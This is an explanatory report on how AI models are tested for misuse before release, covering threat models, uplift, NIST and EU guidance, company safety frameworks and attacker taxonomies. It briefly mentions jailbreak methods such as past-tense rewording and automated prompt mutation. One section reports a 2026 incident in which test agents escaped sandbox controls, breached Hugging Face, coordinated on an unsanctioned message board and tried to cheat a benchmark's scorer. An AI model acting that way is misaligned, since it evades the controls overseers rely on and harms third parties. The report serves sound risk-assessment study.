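# Testing AI for misuse when the form of the threat is unknown

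## What is unknown when a model is tested for misuse

Misuse is the use of an AI system by someone who intends harm. Before a company releases a new general-purpose model, one that can write, program and answer questions in many fields, it usually tests whether the model could help such a person. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run tests. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks get most of the attention, but misuse also includes ordinary crime. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists scams, fraud and blackmail among the misuses that already happen, though systematic data on how common or serious they are remains scarce.

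Testers do much of this work before a model is released, when nobody has yet used it in an attack. They have to assume an attacker and a plan of attack. The usefulness of the results depends on how well those assumptions match the people who later try to misuse the model.

### Terms, and a bank to try them on

A swindler with no technical skill wants money from a bank's customers. He plans to pose as bank staff and persuade them to send him a payment, and he asks a chatbot to write the messages. His case has four parts: the attacker, the goal, the route to harm and the way of using AI. A combination of these four parts is a threat design, and changing any part makes a new one. A threat model is a written account of the one or more threat designs that an evaluation or a defence assumes.

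Uplift is how much access to a model raises an attacker's chance of success, or reduces the money, time or effort an attack takes, compared with other available means. The comparison matters because the swindler could already copy old scam letters. Suppose (all figures here are invented) that 2 in 100 recipients pay when he copies letters and 3 in 100 pay when the chatbot writes them. The uplift is the difference, one percentage point. If the chatbot's letters are no better than the copied ones but let him send 400 a week instead of 100, his chance per letter stays the same while his victims rise from two a week to eight. A tester who graded only how persuasive the letters are would report no uplift in that case.

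Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A tester who asks once for a fake bank letter and gets a clumsy one has learnt little, since a patient swindler may try thirty wordings or give the model genuine bank letters to imitate. A safeguard is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers or banning the swindler's account. The bank also has its own defences, such as delaying large payments to new recipients, which work whether or not the swindler used AI.

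### Four things a tester may not know

The obvious unknown is who will attack. It could be a lone swindler, an organised group with money and staff, or a bank employee who knows which checks matter.

The tester also doesn't know what the attacker will aim at or what route they will take. One attacker might go after the bank's own money with false loan applications. Another might not want money, and might spread a rumour that the bank is about to fail so that customers rush to withdraw their savings. The tester would learn almost nothing about the rumour from a test of fake staff messages.

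Testers also don't know how an attacker will get help from the model. He may ask openly, or break the job into pieces that each look innocent. He may avoid the company's chatbot and use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Small differences can matter. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get it past a model's safety training.

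The last unknown is which defences the attacker will meet, both the safeguards on the model and everything outside it. A model that writes perfect letters adds little to a swindler's takings while the bank delays suspicious payments, but the same model may add a great deal once the bank drops the delay.

The uplift a model gives an attacker depends on four unknowns: who the attacker is, their goal and route, how they use the model, and the defences they face. If each had only three possible values, there would be 81 combinations. A single test measures the uplift for one of them, and any claim about the other 80 needs a separate argument.

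Some of those arguments are reasonable. If skilled testers with plenty of time cannot get a usable letter out of the model, a less able swindler with less time probably cannot either. But this inference covers only whether the attack succeeds, and the uplift from the model may be larger for less skilled people. A professional fraudster who already writes good letters gains nothing from the chatbot, while a beginner gains a lot. A test that used only professionals would therefore put the uplift near zero and miss the people whom the model helps most. A result about letters also doesn't carry over to loan applications, however skilled the testers are.

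Finding no risks in a model is weak evidence that the risks are low. Bengio and colleagues give this warning about red teams, people asked to act as attackers to find weaknesses early. These teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

### The official account

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is voluntary guidance on these problems from NIST, the US standards agency, mainly for companies that build large general-purpose models. Its basic unit is the threat profile, which resembles the threat design in the bank example. A profile consists of a malicious task, the actor who might attempt it, how that actor could use the model, and how harm would follow. One capability can belong to several profiles. For instance, a criminal gang and a state might both use a model to find weaknesses in software, and NIST treats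 these as separate profiles.

The procedure begins before training. Developers forecast what the planned model will be able to do from "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar abilities. They use the forecast to list threat profiles, recording how they chose the profiles and why they think the list covers enough. For each profile, they then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, relative to what attackers could do with tools they already have. NIST calls this difference "marginal risk". The estimate should also account for how many malicious actors there may be and the barriers they face.

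As arithmetic, those instructions come to something like this:

extra harm = Σᵢ (N′ᵢ p′ᵢ − Nᵢ pᵢ) Hᵢ

Here i runs over the threat profiles on the list, N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from one success. The primed values are those with the model available. The formula is an interpretation of the method, not NIST's own, but it shows that a threat nobody put on the list adds zero to the total, however large its true contribution.

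NIST acknowledges several difficulties. Harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. A swindler, for example, still has to receive the money and keep it. Developers may lack the time, equipment or niche expertise of a real attacker, and a realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. Performance on one task may not predict performance on another that looks similar. NIST suggests that evaluators allow for any gap between their own effort and an attacker's, and that developers leave a margin of safety between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect in the world. The margin should be larger where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle how large a margin would cover a threat missing from the list.

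The document is still a draft. NIST published the first version in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which announced the second version, stressed marginal risk and invited comments until 15 March 2025. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* ends with the close of that consultation, and there is no sign of a later version.

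NIST and two other US agencies published ten practices for AI incidents on 16 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these cover significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction from its operator or any adversary. Misuse falls outside this definition because someone, such as a swindler, instructs the AI.

### Awareness and understanding

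A threat can be missing from a list for more than one reason. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sorts risks by whether assessors are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from industries such as nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors trace the sequences of events that could end in disaster and estimate the likelihood and severity of each. Because AI has so little history from which to calculate frequencies, the paper uses broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

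Their own examples mostly concern the behaviour of AI systems, such as a system that predictably exploits flaws in its reward function. The same four cells also apply to the bank.

| Cell | Meaning | Example at the bank | Methods that Wisakanto and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Assessors are aware of the risk and understand it | Messages in the bank's name. The bank has years of records on how many customers pay, and testers can measure what a chatbot adds. | Measurement, systematic reduction of hazards |
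| Known unknowns | Assessors are aware of the risk but do not understand it | Automated agents that hold long conversations with thousands of customers at once. The fraud team expects attempts but has no success rate. | Scenario modelling, simulations, forward-looking threat modelling |
| Unknown knowns | Assessors are not aware of the risk, though the knowledge exists | Branch staff know that one security check tends to lapse on busy days. The model's testers never asked them. | Monitoring after release, rigorous testing, critical review of assumptions |
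| Unknown unknowns | Assessors are neither aware of the risk nor understand it | Only hindsight can fill this cell: say, a fraud that works because a new payment service and a new feature of the model happen to fit together. | Adaptive threat modelling, exploration of failures, repeated assessment |

Which cell a gap belongs in depends on whose knowledge counts. The lapsing check is a known known to the branch staff and an unknown known to the testers, so it is the easiest gap to close, because closing it takes a conversation rather than new research. More ordinary testing helps mainly with known knowns. It narrows the estimate for the fake messages but does not improve the estimate for the payment-service fraud. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly criticize model evaluations in general for relying on a limited set of harm scenarios fixed in advance and establishing only a lower bound on what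 a model can do. For unknown unknowns, they recommend an ample buffer in the assessed risk, which is roughly NIST's conclusion too.

### Thresholds, and the list behind them

The large developers base their release decisions on measured capabilities. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The company names a kind of harm, describes a level of capability at which a model would make that harm much more likely, and tests its models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company applies safeguards it specified beforehand, or stops.

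OpenAI's framework has two levels. "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards and security controls. "Critical" means that a model could open up unprecedented routes, and OpenAI then halts further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Google DeepMind also uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds.

The scheme works fairly well when a measurement is uncertain. In 2025, several developers announced that a model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. Uncertainty about which harms to list does not lead to the same precaution, because a company cannot set a capability level for a harm it has not named, so no test result can trigger a response to it.

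Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that its thresholds reflected "our current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic risks" and that it might identify more. It also promised to keep a separate list of capabilities that seemed worrying but had no threshold yet.

Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. Bengio and colleagues' table of what 12 developers cover has no separate heading for fraud, though "cybersecurity" may include some of it. So the bank's swindler could gain a lot from a new model that crosses no threshold. This narrow scope is partly deliberate, because the frameworks are meant for catastrophes and a threshold for harm in general would be impossible to measure. It is harder to defend where an unlisted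 route leads to a harm as grave as the listed ones.

Even a listed threat can leave parts of the combination unspecified. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies often fail to specify whether a threshold concerns a novice or an expert attacker, or whether it covers the model alone or the model together with its surroundings. It also criticizes many frameworks for comparing a new model with existing AI systems instead of with what people could do without AI. In the bank example, suppose that five successive models each raise the swindler's success rate by half a percentage point. No single release looks alarming compared with the one before it, but together they more than double the rate, from 2 in 100 to 4.5 in 100.

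Testers start by listing possible threats and describing the attackers behind them. They then choose a kind of test, draw out the model's abilities and measure how much safeguards slow an attacker down. After release, developers look for misuse, including misuse that fits no known pattern, and match their response to whoever is behind it. They also have to choose defences for when no threat model deserves much trust.

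## How a list of possible threats is drawn up

Nobody can write down every way to misuse a general-purpose model, so analysts use procedures to get past their first few ideas. These procedures differ mainly in their starting point, which can be a disaster, something a new model can do, the steps of a known attack, a grid of attributes, or a tester's unguided exploration of the model. The starting point largely determines which threats end up on the list.

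### From the harm back, and from the model forward

An analyst who works backwards picks a severe outcome and asks what would have to happen just before it, and before that. At the bank, the outcome might be that ten thousand customers lose their savings within a week. Either customers must send the money themselves or criminals must get into their accounts. Customers will send it only if they believe a message or a caller. The money is gone for good only if the payment delay fails and the receiving accounts stay open long enough for the criminals to empty them. The analyst keeps going until she reaches steps where a model could help. Risk managers in other industries have long drawn such chains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a version drawn as a fish, with the event as the head and its possible causes as the bones.

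The harmful outcomes on the list often come from past events. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) suggests surveying specialists, holding workshops and studying past catastrophes such as NotPetya, malware that crippled companies around the world in 2017.

Working backwards keeps attention on the gravest harms and can begin before the model exists. But it finds only routes to outcomes that somebody thought to put at the top. It also works poorly for harms that reinforce themselves. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research warning that the fish diagram is ill-suited to non-linear interactions. In the example of the bank rumour, each withdrawal frightens other customers into withdrawing, so no simple chain of causes leads from the run on the bank back to one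 message.

The list can also miss harm made up of many small losses. A swindler who takes a little from each of many victims never causes a single disaster, and whether he appears on the list depends on how the analyst words the outcome. Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, has a threshold for widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale, so his fraud would count toward the total damage.

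An analyst working forwards starts with something the new model can do that older ones could not, and asks who would have a use for it. Suppose a model can hold a phone conversation in any regional accent. A swindler could use it to pose as bank staff to customers, as a customer to the bank, or as a manager to a junior employee. An analyst who had started from the scam in which fake bank staff fool customers might well have missed the other two.

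Starting from a model's abilities can reveal threats with no precedent, but only for abilities that somebody has noticed. It also encourages people to look at the model alone. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and give less systematic attention to how and where people deploy it. A model with access to a bank's payment system creates threats that the same model in a chat window does not.

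The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) advises combining the two directions. In the bank example, working backward from the harm might lead to the requirement that someone hold ten thousand convincing conversations, while working forward might start from the model's ability to hold one. A threat is worth testing when the model can do something the harm requires. Harms that the model doesn't help cause, and abilities with no known harmful use, are worth reviewing when the next model arrives.

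A list made this way soon grows too long, so developers filter it. The Forum gives four features that make a risk suitable for a company's framework: the model adds risk beyond existing tools, the harm would be severe and large, there is a credible pathway to it, and it would be sudden or irreversible. The credibility requirement makes unfamiliar threats harder to include, since nobody has mapped a pathway for a threat that nobody has studied. The Forum partly recognises this problem, accepting that an unlikely risk can still be credible and that developers have little evidence to judge by, but it also cautions them against becoming too speculative.

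It helps if the analyst records which threats were rejected and why. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether a missing threat was considered and dropped or never came up. Ziosi and colleagues recommend a register that records the scope, the assumptions, the methods used to find risks, and each later change.

### Stages and combinations

Security analysts often split an attack into a "kill chain", the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. They can draw on public catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, which lists attackers' tactics and techniques. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks in the chain, the steps that hold attackers back most, and to ask whether a model would make those steps easier.

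Suppose a fraud against one group of customers takes a swindler 300 hours: 10 to collect names, 20 to write messages, 200 to talk with the people who reply, 30 to set up accounts that can receive the money and 40 to move it on. A model that cuts the writing to 1 hour saves him about 6% of his time, while one that cuts the talking to 10 hours saves him 63%. In the second case, the accounts and money transfers take up 70 of the remaining 110 hours, so the next ability to watch for is helping with those tasks.

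The weakness of this method is that it takes the stages of an attack from past attacks, which were shaped by human limits. A swindler, for example, collects names because he has time to talk to only a few people and wants promising ones. With a model that can hold thousands of conversations at once, he could skip that stage and contact everybody. An analyst who asks only which existing stages become easier will miss an attack with different stages.

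Guide words are a more mechanical way to vary a familiar sequence. In a hazard and operability study, a method engineers use on industrial plants, a team applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system. Applying "no" to the bank's payment delay leads the team to ask who could remove the delay. Applying "more" to conversations leads it to consider thousands at once. The team therefore has to ask even the questions that nobody found interesting. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such methods are difficult to apply to general-purpose AI, because engineers developed them for bounded and predictable systems. An engineer can list a plant's pipes and valves, but there is no comparable parts list for a model that answers questions on any subject.

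The most thorough procedure is to list the attributes of an attack, give each a set of values and go through the combinations. It also becomes unmanageable the fastest. The four unknowns at the bank, with three values each, gave 81 combinations. The Forum recommends that a detailed scenario specify the attacker, the weakness exploited, the technique, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Five values for each of these five attributes would give 3,125 combinations.

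Software testers use a shortcut for this problem, choosing cases so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. For the bank, nine cases are enough.

| Case | Attacker | Goal and route | Way of using AI | Bank's payment delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone swindler | Fake staff messages | Asks openly | All payments |
| 2 | Lone swindler | False loan applications | Splits the job into pieces | Large payments only |
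| 3 | Lone swindler | Rumour that the bank is failing | Open-weight model | None |
| 4 | Organised group | Fake staff messages | Splits the job into pieces | None |
| 5 | Organised group | False loan applications | Open-weight model | All payments |
| 6 | Organised group | Rumour that the bank is failing | Asks openly | Large payments only |
| 7 | Bank employee | Fake staff messages | Open-weight model | Large payments only |
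| 8 | Bank employee | False loan applications | Asks openly | None |
| 9 | Bank employee | Rumour that the bank is failing | Splits the job into pieces | All payments |

Without the grid, workshop participants would probably skip Case 9, because few people would think of an employee who spreads a rumour about her own bank and disguises her requests to the chatbot. But the shortcut can miss a harm that depends on three particular values together. For example, none of the nine cases has an organised group spreading the rumour with an open-weight model.

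A grid also makes gaps visible. The Forum notes that company frameworks generally set no cyber thresholds for highly skilled and well-resourced attackers, which would appear on a grid as an empty row. But a grid covers only the values its designers put on it. If they left out partner companies with access to the bank's systems, none of the 81 combinations will include them, and the grid will still look complete. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a similar warning that taxonomies of AI risk can give a misleading sense of completeness.

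### Testers with no assigned target

In open-ended exploration, a company gives testers the model, tools and time, and asks them to look for anything harmful. It's the only one of these procedures in which nobody has to name the threat beforehand. One tester might be a former branch employee who knows about the lapsing security check and thinks to test whether the model can predict the bank's busy days from public information.

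A tester's findings depend on what she can recognise. A software engineer might read past an answer that would alarm a fraud investigator, so the mix of professions probably matters more than the number of testers. If a hundred hours of exploration turn up nothing, the model may be harmless in that respect, or the company may have hired the wrong people. It is also unclear when to stop testing.

Much of what is called red teaming is narrower than this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) discusses automated tools such as GPTFuzz, which repeatedly alter prompts to find one that gets past a model's defences. These tools find new instances of risks that their makers already understood, such as new wordings of a request for a fake bank letter. To find other kinds of risk, the paper recommends more open-ended methods, including tests in which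 several models interact and ways for outsiders to submit findings.

Real incidents can reveal threats that testers did not imagine, because they show what actual attackers tried. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers study how people use their models after release or consult experts from fields outside the current list. Public incident databases are less dependable for this purpose. Ziosi and colleagues note that many rely on voluntary reports, so they may favour the incidents that attracted the most attention over the most likely or the worst. They also cannot include a type of attack that nobody has noticed yet.

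### How much effort goes to unforeseen threats

Most published tests aren't designed to find unexpected threats. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and sorted them by awareness and understanding, as Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks. Yu's team classed 170 as tests of known knowns, 33 of known unknowns, 5 of unknown knowns and 2 of unknown unknowns.

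One study used language models to write new tests for other language models, and a second, LLMArena, made several models interact. Together they revealed patterns such as herding, where models follow one another, and abilities that get worse as models get larger. These findings concern how models behave and tell us little about what a criminal might do with one. There may well be no benchmark that searches for unforeseen misuse.

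The figure of 2 in 210 somewhat exaggerates the neglect. The review covers all of AI safety, including areas such as bias and offensive language where predefined tests make sense. Benchmarks are also poorly suited to finding unexpected threats, because a fixed set of questions can contain only what its authors thought to ask. The count would leave out a team that spent a year exploring a model and published no benchmark. Still, the review shows that a good benchmark score is very little evidence about threats outside the benchmark. Many authors don't make this clear, since only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit statement of their blind spots.

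Company policies have a similar gap. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. Every company scored between 0 and 10% on identifying previously unknown risks. Zero means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 10% means that it barely does. Amazon and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks". But none of the 12 companies describes a process for finding new risks or commits to updating its risk models with what its red teams find.

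Harsh marking doesn't easily explain the low score on unknown risks, though it could explain why scores were low in general (the median over all criteria was only 18%). A company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would score 75% for governance, but there is almost no existing practice on unknown risks to copy. Anthropic has promised to keep a list of worrying capabilities without thresholds, which gives it a place to record new threats but no method for finding them.

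SaferAI's scores measure only what companies promised in their frameworks, and the companies may do better in practice. Anthropic, for example, got no credit for the open-ended red teaming it described in a 2022 research paper. The scores also reflect policies as of 2025, and Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026, so its near-zero score may no longer be fair.

The industry as a whole shows few signs of change in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, which draws on discussions among its member companies, advises developers to keep updating their threat models from incident reports and security research. This is good advice, but it isn't binding. The cyber thresholds the report collects still centre on the familiar scenarios of help for non-experts and attacks that run without human intervention.

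### What the EU Code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile a wider list of their own, taking into account general research, what they learn from monitoring similar models, and serious incidents and near misses. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios of how it could come about.

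The wider list starts from broad headings such as public health, public security and fundamental rights. The appendices in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, give economic security as one example of what companies should consider. Fraud against bank customers could be listed under economic security, provided the risk is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Widespread automated fraud might meet these conditions, but fraud by a lone swindler would not.

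SaferAI looked for this kind of process in the 12 frameworks and did not find it. Companies must also describe the process, along with their assumptions about how people will use the model, in a report to the EU's AI Office. The office can then question what they report, although the Code lets companies judge how many scenarios are appropriate.

The Code also requires open-ended testing, so a signatory can't rely on fixed benchmarks alone. However, this requirement is part of the analysis of risks that the company has already identified, and its stated purpose is to improve understanding of those risks. A company could meet it by letting testers explore cyberattacks freely, without having anyone look for threats outside its list. Some of what these testers find will still reach the next list, because near misses and monitoring results feed into it. The Code also requires companies to give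 independent evaluators access to a released model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and those evaluators may look for threats outside the company's list.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code wrote in an accompanying statement in July 2025 that nobody at the AI Office, the regulator, had the job of scanning the frontier of AI development. They asked for a foresight unit to do it.

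### Estimating what a list lacks

No one can count the threats missing from a list, but two methods from other fields can estimate the number from the pattern of threats people have found. Both give a definite figure that is easy to trust too much.

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For threats, two teams search separately for routes to the same harm. Suppose that team A finds 20 routes, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found 10 of A's 20 routes, which is half. If B's search was equally good everywhere, B found half of all the routes there are. B found 15, so there are about 30:

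estimated total = (A's routes × B's routes) / routes in common = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams have 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different routes, so about 5 remain unseen.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as the same route. If a stricter judge finds only 8 matches, the estimated total rises to 37 or 38, and the number of unseen routes rises from 5 to about 10. With counts this small, chance could also move the estimate by several routes in either direction.

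Correlation between the teams causes a larger error. The calculation assumes that a route on A's list is no easier for B to find than any other, but real teams read the same papers and think of the same obvious attacks. Suppose there are 60 routes, 20 obvious and 40 obscure, and each team has a 70% chance of finding any obvious route and a 5% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team will find 16, with about 10 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 26 routes, implying that the teams missed 4, when they actually missed 38. Routes that neither team could have thought of don't affect the formula's result at all.

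Estimating the total number of threats from the overlap between two teams' lists gives better evidence that the combined list is incomplete than that it is complete. If two teams of similar background list few of the same threats, the combined list is almost certainly far from complete. If their lists overlap a great deal, the teams may have found most of the threats, or they may simply think alike. Drawing one team from fraud investigators and the other from machine-learning engineers reduces this problem, as long as the teams don't compare notes or divide the work between them. Dividing the work artificially reduces the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

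Good-Turing estimation needs only one collection of cases. Alan Turing devised it during the Second World War while breaking German ciphers, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a developer has recorded 200 cases of misuse and sorted them into types, and 12 of the types have occurred only once. The chance that the next case belongs to a new type is then roughly

types seen once / all cases = 12 / 200 = 6%

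Twelve of the 200 cases are the only one of their type. If one of the 200 were picked at random and treated as the latest to arrive, there would be a 6% chance that its type did not appear among the other 199. If nothing changes, about 6% of the next 50 cases, or 3, will be of types that are not on the list.

The 6% is the share of future cases that belong to types not yet seen. It does not measure how many types are missing, since one fairly common type or hundreds of very rare ones could produce the same figure. It also does not measure severity, and a single case of an unseen type could ruin the bank.

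The method assumes that the next case is independent of the last 200 and comes from the same source. Cases of misuse often aren't independent, because one gang may account for 40 of them or a trick may spread through a forum in a week. Attackers also respond to defences. Suppose 80 of the 200 cases were fake staff messages and the bank finds a way to block them. If those swindlers keep trying and half of them turn to something new, new types will make up at least 20% of attempts instead of 6%. The estimate is therefore too low just after a defence starts working. The 200 cases also include only misuse that somebody noticed, so the estimate leaves out any type that always escapes detection.

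Even so, both figures are worth working out. They take little work once the searches or the records exist, and a rising share of types seen only once is a reasonable sign that the list is going out of date. Reading "about 5 missing" as an upper limit would be a mistake.

### The Hugging Face breach

Both estimates count threats of a kind somebody has already defined, so they can miss a harm that falls outside the definition. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the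 models were running with reduced safeguards.

The models did this without being told to. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack lasting several days that the AI agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt's summary puts the number of agents at about 1,200. In both this summary and the July account the agents were trying to get a better score, but the summary describes more than a search for answers. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to trick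 the scoring system into accepting cheats.

A threat list for misuse has no place for this incident, because misuse requires a person who intends harm and here there was none. Most developers' cyber threat models do include the route to harm, a break-in at another company, and OpenAI was measuring the ability to carry one out at the time. But a grid like the bank's lists only human attackers, and an analyst working backwards from a breach at Hugging Face would have put a criminal or a hostile state at the start of the chain.

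Someone could have foreseen the Hugging Face breach. Loss of control is one of the EU Code's four named risks, and the Code's list of possible sources of risk includes models "colluding" with other AI systems. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's own technical report. Under the Code, companies are supposed to consider such near misses when they draw up their next list.

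OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, but if this assessment is right, it already had a defence that could have caught the attack and was using it on customers' activity but not on the agents in its own tests.

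## Describing attackers of different skill and means

The bank's grid divided attackers into lone swindlers, organised groups and bank employees. Labels like these are enough for a list of threats, but a tester who has to imitate an organised group must also decide how long the imitation attack may last, how many times it may fail and what software it may use.

Companies often place attackers on a single scale that runs from novices through experts to states. The scale is easy to use, but it works only if skill, money, time, staff and access rise together, and often they don't. Suppose one attacker is a clerk in a bank's payments department and another is a gang of five criminals. The clerk knows which safeguards matter and can wait a year for a good moment, but he can't program and has only a few hundred dollars to spend. The gang has money and able programmers, but none of them has worked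 in a bank. Ranking the two would mean weighing the clerk's patience against the gang's programming skill, and the result would depend on the crime.

### Six attributes

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, replaces the single scale with six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers. Zhang proposed the taxonomy in a master's capstone project at Tsinghua University, and it has no official standing. It covers weapons and cyberattacks and is meant chiefly for developers of open-weight models, because they can't take a model back once people have downloaded it.

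| Attribute | What it covers | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill in using, running and changing AI models | Basic: writes prompts in existing apps. Intermediate: runs models independently. Advanced: builds software around a model. Expert: changes a model's parameters. Pioneer: does what the field thought impossible. |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field before any help from AI | Uninformed. Aware: can follow a procedure. Educated: can plan an approach. Skilled: can carry it out and solve problems alone. Authoritative: can innovate. |
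| Organisation | The people involved and how they work together | One person or a cluster of up to 4. A group of about 4 to 12 with an informal leader. 12 to 30 with defined roles. 30 to 100 with a central command. An institution of 100 or more. |
| Infrastructure | Equipment and access already in hand | Public resources. Restricted resources that someone else controls. Purpose-built resources of the attacker's own. Large, lasting facilities. |
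| Money | What the attacker could still buy | Under $1,000. Up to $50,000. Up to $1 million. Up to $10 million. More. |
| Time | How long the attacker pursues the goal, including preparation | Under a day. Up to a week. Up to a month. Up to six months. Longer. |

Technical sophistication here means only skill with AI. A skilled hacker who uses a chatbot the way most people do would be in the lowest tier for technical sophistication but a high tier for domain knowledge.

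The tiers allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 different attackers. Nobody could test them all, and Zhang doesn't suggest it. A developer would pick a few profiles, write them down before testing and design the test around them, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they see its results.

The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. Zhang's evidence on money comes mainly from a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost $50,000 or less. Above that level, the evidence is a few famous cases. The attacks of September 11 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on making a nerve agent and killed far fewer people. An attacker's budget is therefore a poor guide to the harm he will do.

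Zhang's data on attackers' time comes from two sources that measure different things. The terrorism figures cover planning before an attack, while the computer intrusion figures, from the security company Mandiant, cover how long intruders stay in a network before anyone notices (a median of 14 days in 2025). A criminal who prepares for three months and then spends two weeks inside a network belongs in the "up to six months" tier by the first measure and the "up to a month" tier by the second. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sources as rough guides.

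Putting a real attacker into the right tiers is also harder than the table suggests. Zhang puts a radicalised microbiology researcher, who works alone and has little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer apps, in the tier for people who run their own models. Zhang also puts a criminal group that rents its infrastructure in the tier for people who own it. If the scheme's designer can be wrong by a tier, two companies describing the same attacker probably won't agree on the tiers. Having several analysts separately rate the same attackers would show how large the problem is.

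### RAND's single scale

A single scale is sensible for some purposes. RAND, a US research organisation, published one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its 2024 report on preventing the theft of a model's trained parameters. As Zhang lists them, the five tiers are amateurs; lone professionals who see an opportunity; criminal syndicates and insiders; standard operations by the leading cyber institutions; and those institutions' top-priority operations. Each tier describes the attacker's people, knowledge, money, equipment and time. The lone professional has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. An attacker in the top tier may have a thousand specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

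RAND's tiers deliberately combine several ways in which attackers differ. By definition, each tier has all the capacities of the tiers below it, so a company can choose the strongest attacker it wants to keep out and build its security to match. This works for theft because there is one thing to guard, and a defence that stops a state's intelligence service should also stop an amateur.

Misuse is different because the model may help a stronger attacker less. The professional fraudster, for example, already writes good letters. Google DeepMind makes a related point in a policy that Zhang quotes. The people most likely to benefit from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the model, though a group in RAND's third tier might. A company that used one scale for both theft and misuse would have to rank these people wrongly for one of the two.

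The scale fits imperfectly even for theft. RAND points out that its third tier includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. When its experts rated how feasible each method of attack was for that tier, they considered whichever member was best at it. The ratings therefore describe an attacker with an employee's access and a hacker's skill, who may not match any real attacker.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the same five tiers to protecting the research ideas behind AI models. The people they consulted rated threats that work through human contact, such as staff who talk too freely, as highly feasible at every tier. If an amateur and a state can both succeed by chatting to an engineer at a conference, knowing the attacker's tier does little to help assess that threat.

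### One test for the clerk, another for the gang

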